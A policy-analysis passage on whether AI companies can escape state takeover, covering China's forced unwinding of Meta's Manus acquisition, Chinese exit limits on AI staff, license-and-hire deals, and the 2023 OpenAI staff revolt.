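The best recent test of whether an AI company can move out of a government's reach is the Chinese company Butterfly Effect. Chinese founders started it in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 the company launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports.

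In May 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for the Chinese AI firm Manus. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that re-incorporating there let the parent company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

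China's commerce ministry announced an assessment on January 8, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the state planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The foreign ministry said it had no information about an exit ban, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

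In a one-line statement on April 27, the planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal (quoted in Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, says China had never before ordered companies to undo a completed deal under its 2021 security review rules. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which O'Melveny takes as a sign that officials looked past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it.

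Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, similarly argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* that moving the headquarters did not help because engineers had developed much of the technology in China, and the founders and data still had close ties to the country. The agency gave no reasons, so this is an informed guess.

Meta had already integrated Manus into its operations. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, which had all owned shares before the sale, eventually bought Manus back for $2 billion. Manus became independent again under its founders on September 1, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

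Manus is poor evidence that firms take value out before an expected nationalization, because nobody has shown that the founders feared a Chinese takeover when they left. American investment rules and access to foreign money are enough to explain the move. China did not take over the company, but the forced sale would count as expropriation under Tomz and Wright's broad definition, even though Meta seems to have recovered most of its money.

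The case is much better evidence about whether moving protects a company. China had no direct authority over a Singaporean company or its American owner, but it had two of the founders in Beijing. Meta also had a reason to cooperate, because it earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. Singapore did not visibly resist. According to a Caixin headline, it said that the affair had not broken local law and that it respected countries' security concerns.

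China may not have recovered everything. A government can order a company to return shares and delete data, but Meta had more than five months to learn how Manus's software worked, and its engineers will remember whatever they learned.

#### Tighter control of people

China has since made it harder for AI companies and their staff to leave. New rules on outbound investment cover sending staff abroad and giving technical guidance or training across borders (Washinmura, *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment*, 2026). Since September 15, officials have also been able to stop citizens from leaving China for breaking its rules on exports or technology trade, if the violation could put the country's industry or technology at risk (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration*, 2026). The law firm Han Kun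 (2026) stresses that a person's job or employer is not enough to justify an exit ban without a violation.

In practice, officials seem to go further. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed approval to travel, and officials have recently extended this requirement to some spouses and children, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. The requirement is not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. Such limits could also speed up departures. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarizes the same reporting, suggests that ambitious specialists may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave.

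The United States could not easily copy this system. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents. Requiring thousands of private employees to ask permission before a holiday abroad would go much further, and courts would probably examine it closely.

### License-and-hire deals

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company hires a lab's key staff and pays to license its technology without buying the lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, an American AI lab, including two of its founders. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million in total, mostly for a license to Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit.

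Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters. Google hired the two founders, both former Google researchers, and about 30 of the company's 130 employees. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion, some of which bought out Character.AI's investors.

Both companies stayed in business but stopped trying to build leading models. Inflection turned to software for businesses, and Character.AI relied more on models that others had trained. A large part of each lab's value had left without a sale of the company. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring and licensing together counted as a merger, but it approved the deal.

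License-and-hire deals could appeal to owners who fear a takeover because the shareholders get paid, which doesn't happen when researchers resign. The new employer pays the lab for a license, and the lab can pass the money on as a dividend. If the license is nonexclusive, the state would still get the weights when it took over the lab, but another company could also use them and would employ the people who knew how to improve them. S. 4825's rule against moving abroad would probably not apply to such a partial transfer.

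This would be hard to do at the largest labs. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, more than 500 times what Google reportedly paid in the Character.AI deal. Few companies could afford even a tenth of that, and the most likely American buyers, such as Google and Microsoft, would face the same bill. A foreign buyer would need enormous data centers as well as money. There is also no sign that fear of a takeover caused either of the 2024 deals. Both labs were small and faced rivals with far more money for computing power.

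### Whether American labs have talked of leaving

No leading American lab appears to have said publicly that it would leave the country to avoid a takeover. In the closest example, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition there blocked the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Altman wrote the following month that he had assured California's attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

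Moving to another U.S. state would not protect a lab from the federal government. The lack of public threats to leave is weak evidence about labs' private plans, because a lab that announced it was taking its models abroad would risk an export order.

### What a state might fail to capture

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had legal control of the company, including its models and contracts, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

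A government that took over a lab against its researchers' wishes could have the same problem. The U.S. Senate bill would give the government half of the lab's shares but no power to make anyone stay. Researchers also know much that they have never written down, such as which promising ideas failed and how to spot early that a training run is going wrong. Li, a scholar quoted in CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), calls this the "tacit layer" and warns that it stops moving between countries when people stop moving.

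Staff departures take little value out for shareholders unless a new employer pays for a license. The possibility that staff would leave may help shareholders more by deterring nationalization, because a government gains less by seizing a company that it cannot run well, as in Opp's model.

But OpenAI's employees could go to Microsoft, which had chips, money and a license to OpenAI's technology. If the government took over every large lab at once, researchers would have to choose among foreign companies, smaller American ones and new ones. New companies can raise money quickly. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in early 2025, raised about $2 billion within months, but that is less than half of what Anthropic spent on short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026.

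How many people left would also depend on the terms. In 2023 OpenAI's staff were supporting a popular chief executive, and the crisis had put a large sale of their own shares at risk. A federal stake of 5 percent would barely affect their wealth, but S. 4825 would halve the value of their shares. A new company could offer them stock free of the tax until its AI revenue passed $200 million a year.

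Staff may become less important if AI models take over more of the research. A state that seized the weights and data centers could then keep improving the models with fewer people. The ability of researchers to leave would protect owners less, and owners would have more reason to worry about who controlled the computing power.
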